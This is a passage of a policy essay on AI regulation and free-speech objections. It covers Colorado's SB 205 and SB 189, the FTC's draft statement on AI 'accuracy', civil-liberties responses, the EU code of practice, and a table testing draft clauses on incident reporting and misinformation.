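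The complaint about Colorado has some basis in arithmetic. Suppose a bank's model marks applicants as likely to default, and that 200 of every 1,000 people in group A would default, compared with 100 in group B. Suppose also that in both groups the model catches 60 percent of the defaulters and is right about half of the people it marks. It will then mark 240 of every 1,000 people in group A and 120 in group B. It will wrongly mark 15 percent of the people in A who would have repaid, but only about 7 percent of those in B. To equalise any of these results, the bank has to move the cut-off for one group, and a mark then no longer indicates the same likelihood of default in both groups. A law that demanded equal results would therefore sometimes reduce accuracy.

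SB 205 required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal results, and US law often lets a business justify unequal results if it needs the test that produces them. The figures in the example also assume that the records are accurate. If past lenders gave group A worse terms, those terms partly explain its higher default rate, and a model trained on that rate would repeat the lenders' mistake rather than measure risk accurately.

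xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that an AI model is a protected form of expression. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. One of its senior officials said that laws making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) Its legal claim, however, rested on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

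The new law, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. The news site CFO Dive reported that it also removes all references to algorithmic discrimination. People still get a notice when an automated system has been used to decide something important about them, and can correct wrong personal data.

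So the part that disappeared was the one critics had called ideological, as with Britain's adult duties in 2022. The causal claim is weaker in Colorado, though, because Polis and other officials had wanted to revise the first law since it passed, fearing it would harm innovation and competition. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, in their regular session and again in a special one. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) traces the new statute to several years of negotiation, in which businesses complained mainly about cost. The lawsuit and the court order may have hurried legislators or strengthened the companies' bargaining position, but legislators already had a deadline because the old law was due to take effect on 30 June.

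### The federal proposal of July 2026

Trump's order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to say when federal law overrides state rules that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) published a draft policy statement. Both FTC commissioners voted for it.

According to the draft, companies advertise their AI systems as helpful and reliable, so customers reasonably expect answers that are accurate and address what they asked. A company that quietly steers its system towards some other goal misleads them, which is illegal when it concerns something that matters to them. Under the draft, complying with a state law that requires the steering is no excuse, and the federal ban on deception overrides such a law as far as the two conflict. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that the draft does not cover ordinary mistakes or the blocking of illegal content.

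A company could protect itself by telling customers what it is doing. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the company would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". A developer that had only tested its system for racial bias would have to describe its product in terms that sound like an admission of wrongdoing.

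The FTC's announcement named only one state law, Colorado's. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the provision on algorithmic discrimination. The draft refers to the "recently revised" act, but that version mostly gives people notices and lets them correct errors, so it is an odd example of a threat to accuracy.

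The FTC accepted comments until 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the agency as processing them. Even a final version would only explain how the agency reads existing law, not create a new rule. Noah Kenney, a consultant on AI governance, told Stateline that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure". Critics of the EU's election guidelines describe those guidelines the same way.

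### The reply from civil rights and free speech groups

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations answered the charge of false results by arguing that bias is itself a form of inaccuracy, and that it arises in AI systems without the law causing it. They cited an image generator that showed some groups in certain jobs less often than those groups really hold them. Correcting that makes the pictures more accurate. They also wrote that the FTC had cited no documented case of a consumer being deceived because a company obeyed a civil rights law. Keith Fentonmiller made the same objection from a free speech position in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), on Techdirt.

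The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) instead distinguished editorial choices from conduct. It argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's decisions about what a chatbot may say, because those are editorial choices. It considered using a model to reject tenants or job applicants to be conduct, in which the state may forbid discrimination just as it could if a person had read the applications. The ACLU's example was a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

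I see no good answer to this from the FTC's side on hiring and housing, since a tenant's score is not a statement to the public. The argument does have a downside for the ACLU's allies, because if a developer's choices about chatbot answers are protected, a state could not order chatbots to avoid stereotypes in ordinary conversation either.

Critics object on free speech grounds that the draft would put a federal agency in charge of accuracy. Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Opponents of Brazil's platform bill had similarly called its regulator a Ministry of Truth. The ACLU added that a duty to disclose "ideological objectives" could itself be compelled speech, and cited the ruling that X won against California.

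The FTC's concern has some merit. If a company promised a politically neutral chatbot and secretly tuned it to favour one party, its customers would have a fair complaint. But the agency can already act against a specific false promise without a general theory of what every user expects from AI.

### From platforms to models

Many of the people who spread the charge that platform laws are censorship now apply it to AI. In December 2024 the staff of Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on the Biden administration's AI policy. The following March Jordan asked 16 technology companies whether that administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. On 5 November 2025, according to the committee, he sent OpenAI the same kind of subpoena that platforms such as Meta and X had already received about their dealings with foreign governments.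 Such a subpoena made more sense for a chatbot after August 2026, when the EU placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the DSA.

White House officials made the charge more broadly. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". That July, in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models meeting standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, preferred the phrase "Orwellian AI". The order is easier to defend than the FTC's draft because a government can choose what it buys. But a company that wants federal contracts still has to guess what officials will consider neutral.

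Political spending on AI has relied on arguments other than censorship. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The network's leaders complained about a patchwork of state laws and the risk of losing to China. Their donors had used the same arguments against SB 1047 and may have kept them because they work.

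### Limits on computing, release and superintelligence

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that a limit on computing power is a limit on speech. Montana wrote a version of this argument into law in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act uses the language of strict scrutiny, requiring any state restriction on the lawful private use of computers that infringes rights to property and free expression to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act binds only Montana's own government.

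In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink because it singled out the press. The case gives some weight to the argument that a state can restrict speech by burdening the tools used to produce it. But a threshold of 10^26 operations does not single out anyone for what they publish. It would apply equally to a model trained on protein structures, and it would not affect a person with a laptop. If a court treated such a limit as a speech restriction at all, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

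A ban on releasing a model's weights comes closer to a ban on publishing, though much would depend on who decides whether to release them. If a developer needed an official's licence to publish the weights, its lawyers could plausibly call that a prior restraint. SB 1047 left the decision to the developer, and the three newer laws don't forbid release.

The bill that would go furthest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". This objection is about the bill's breadth, and it is probably stronger than a free speech objection. A court considering the free speech question would also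 ask whether the ban covered far more than the danger required.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

European rules on AI have been called censorship less often than the DSA, although one of them seems open to that charge. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The last covers the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception, which California left out.

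Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers harmful manipulation. It said that other parts of the rules would hurt innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Musk had been calling the DSA censorship for more than a year by then, so xAI's choice suggests that the manipulation clause did not alarm the company. Its view could change if the Commission fined a developer over a model's political answers.

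### Four questions for anyone drafting a rule

The disputes so far have been about a few features of a clause: whether the duty depends on what a model says, who decides what is true, whether the required disclosure is factual, and whether an official can order removal. A drafter can check these before critics do. The answers differ for two invented clauses. One reads, "A developer must report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours." The other reads, "A developer must take reasonable steps to reduce its model's ability to produce persuasive misinformation."

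| Question | Incident report | Duty to reduce persuasive misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the duty depend on what a model says? | Rarely, for example if it helped someone build a weapon | Always |
| Who decides what is true? | Investigators can check the events | The developer, then a regulator or a court |
| Is the disclosure factual? | Mostly | No, because the developer must first define misinformation |
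| Can an official order removal? | No | Not directly, but a fine could make the developer retrain the model |

Incident reporting raises few speech problems, and California's SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Legislators still gave up a good deal of safety coverage. Under the law, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, while SB 1047 would have required a report whether or not the theft caused harm. A report is of limited use once a stolen model has hurt someone. A drafter could restore the wider duty without making the clause more vulnerable to a censorship charge, because the duty doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

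California exempts incident reports from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish only anonymous totals. This protects trade secrets and keeps officials from using publicity to push a company towards the answers they prefer, but researchers and customers will not learn which company's model was involved in an incident.

The misinformation clause fails on almost every question, and a drafter could repair it in several ways. One is to measure how persuasive a model is without judging whether its claims are true. The developer would run trials on how far its model shifts people's opinions, on topics the developer chooses, and publish the method and results, which are facts about a product. But nobody would have to act on a bad result, and a propagandist could use the reports to find the most persuasive model.

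A second repair is to target false identity by barring automated accounts from posing as humans. This rule would have covered the Reddit experiment, and officials could enforce it without taking a position on Black Lives Matter. It would not cover a person who posts a chatbot's arguments under his own name, and foreign campaigns would ignore it.

A third approach is to list a few falsehoods that anyone can check, such as a wrong election date or polling place. American courts would still treat this as a content-based rule, though the state could defend it as a narrow clause that serves a strong interest. The list would not cover most political falsehoods, including the ones that worry people most, because they mix true and false claims that no official can sort quickly.

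The remaining choice is to leave persuasion out, as California and New York did. That avoids the argument over censorship, but if a model talked a hundred thousand people out of voting, its developer would have nothing to report under either law, because nobody would have died and no property would have been damaged.
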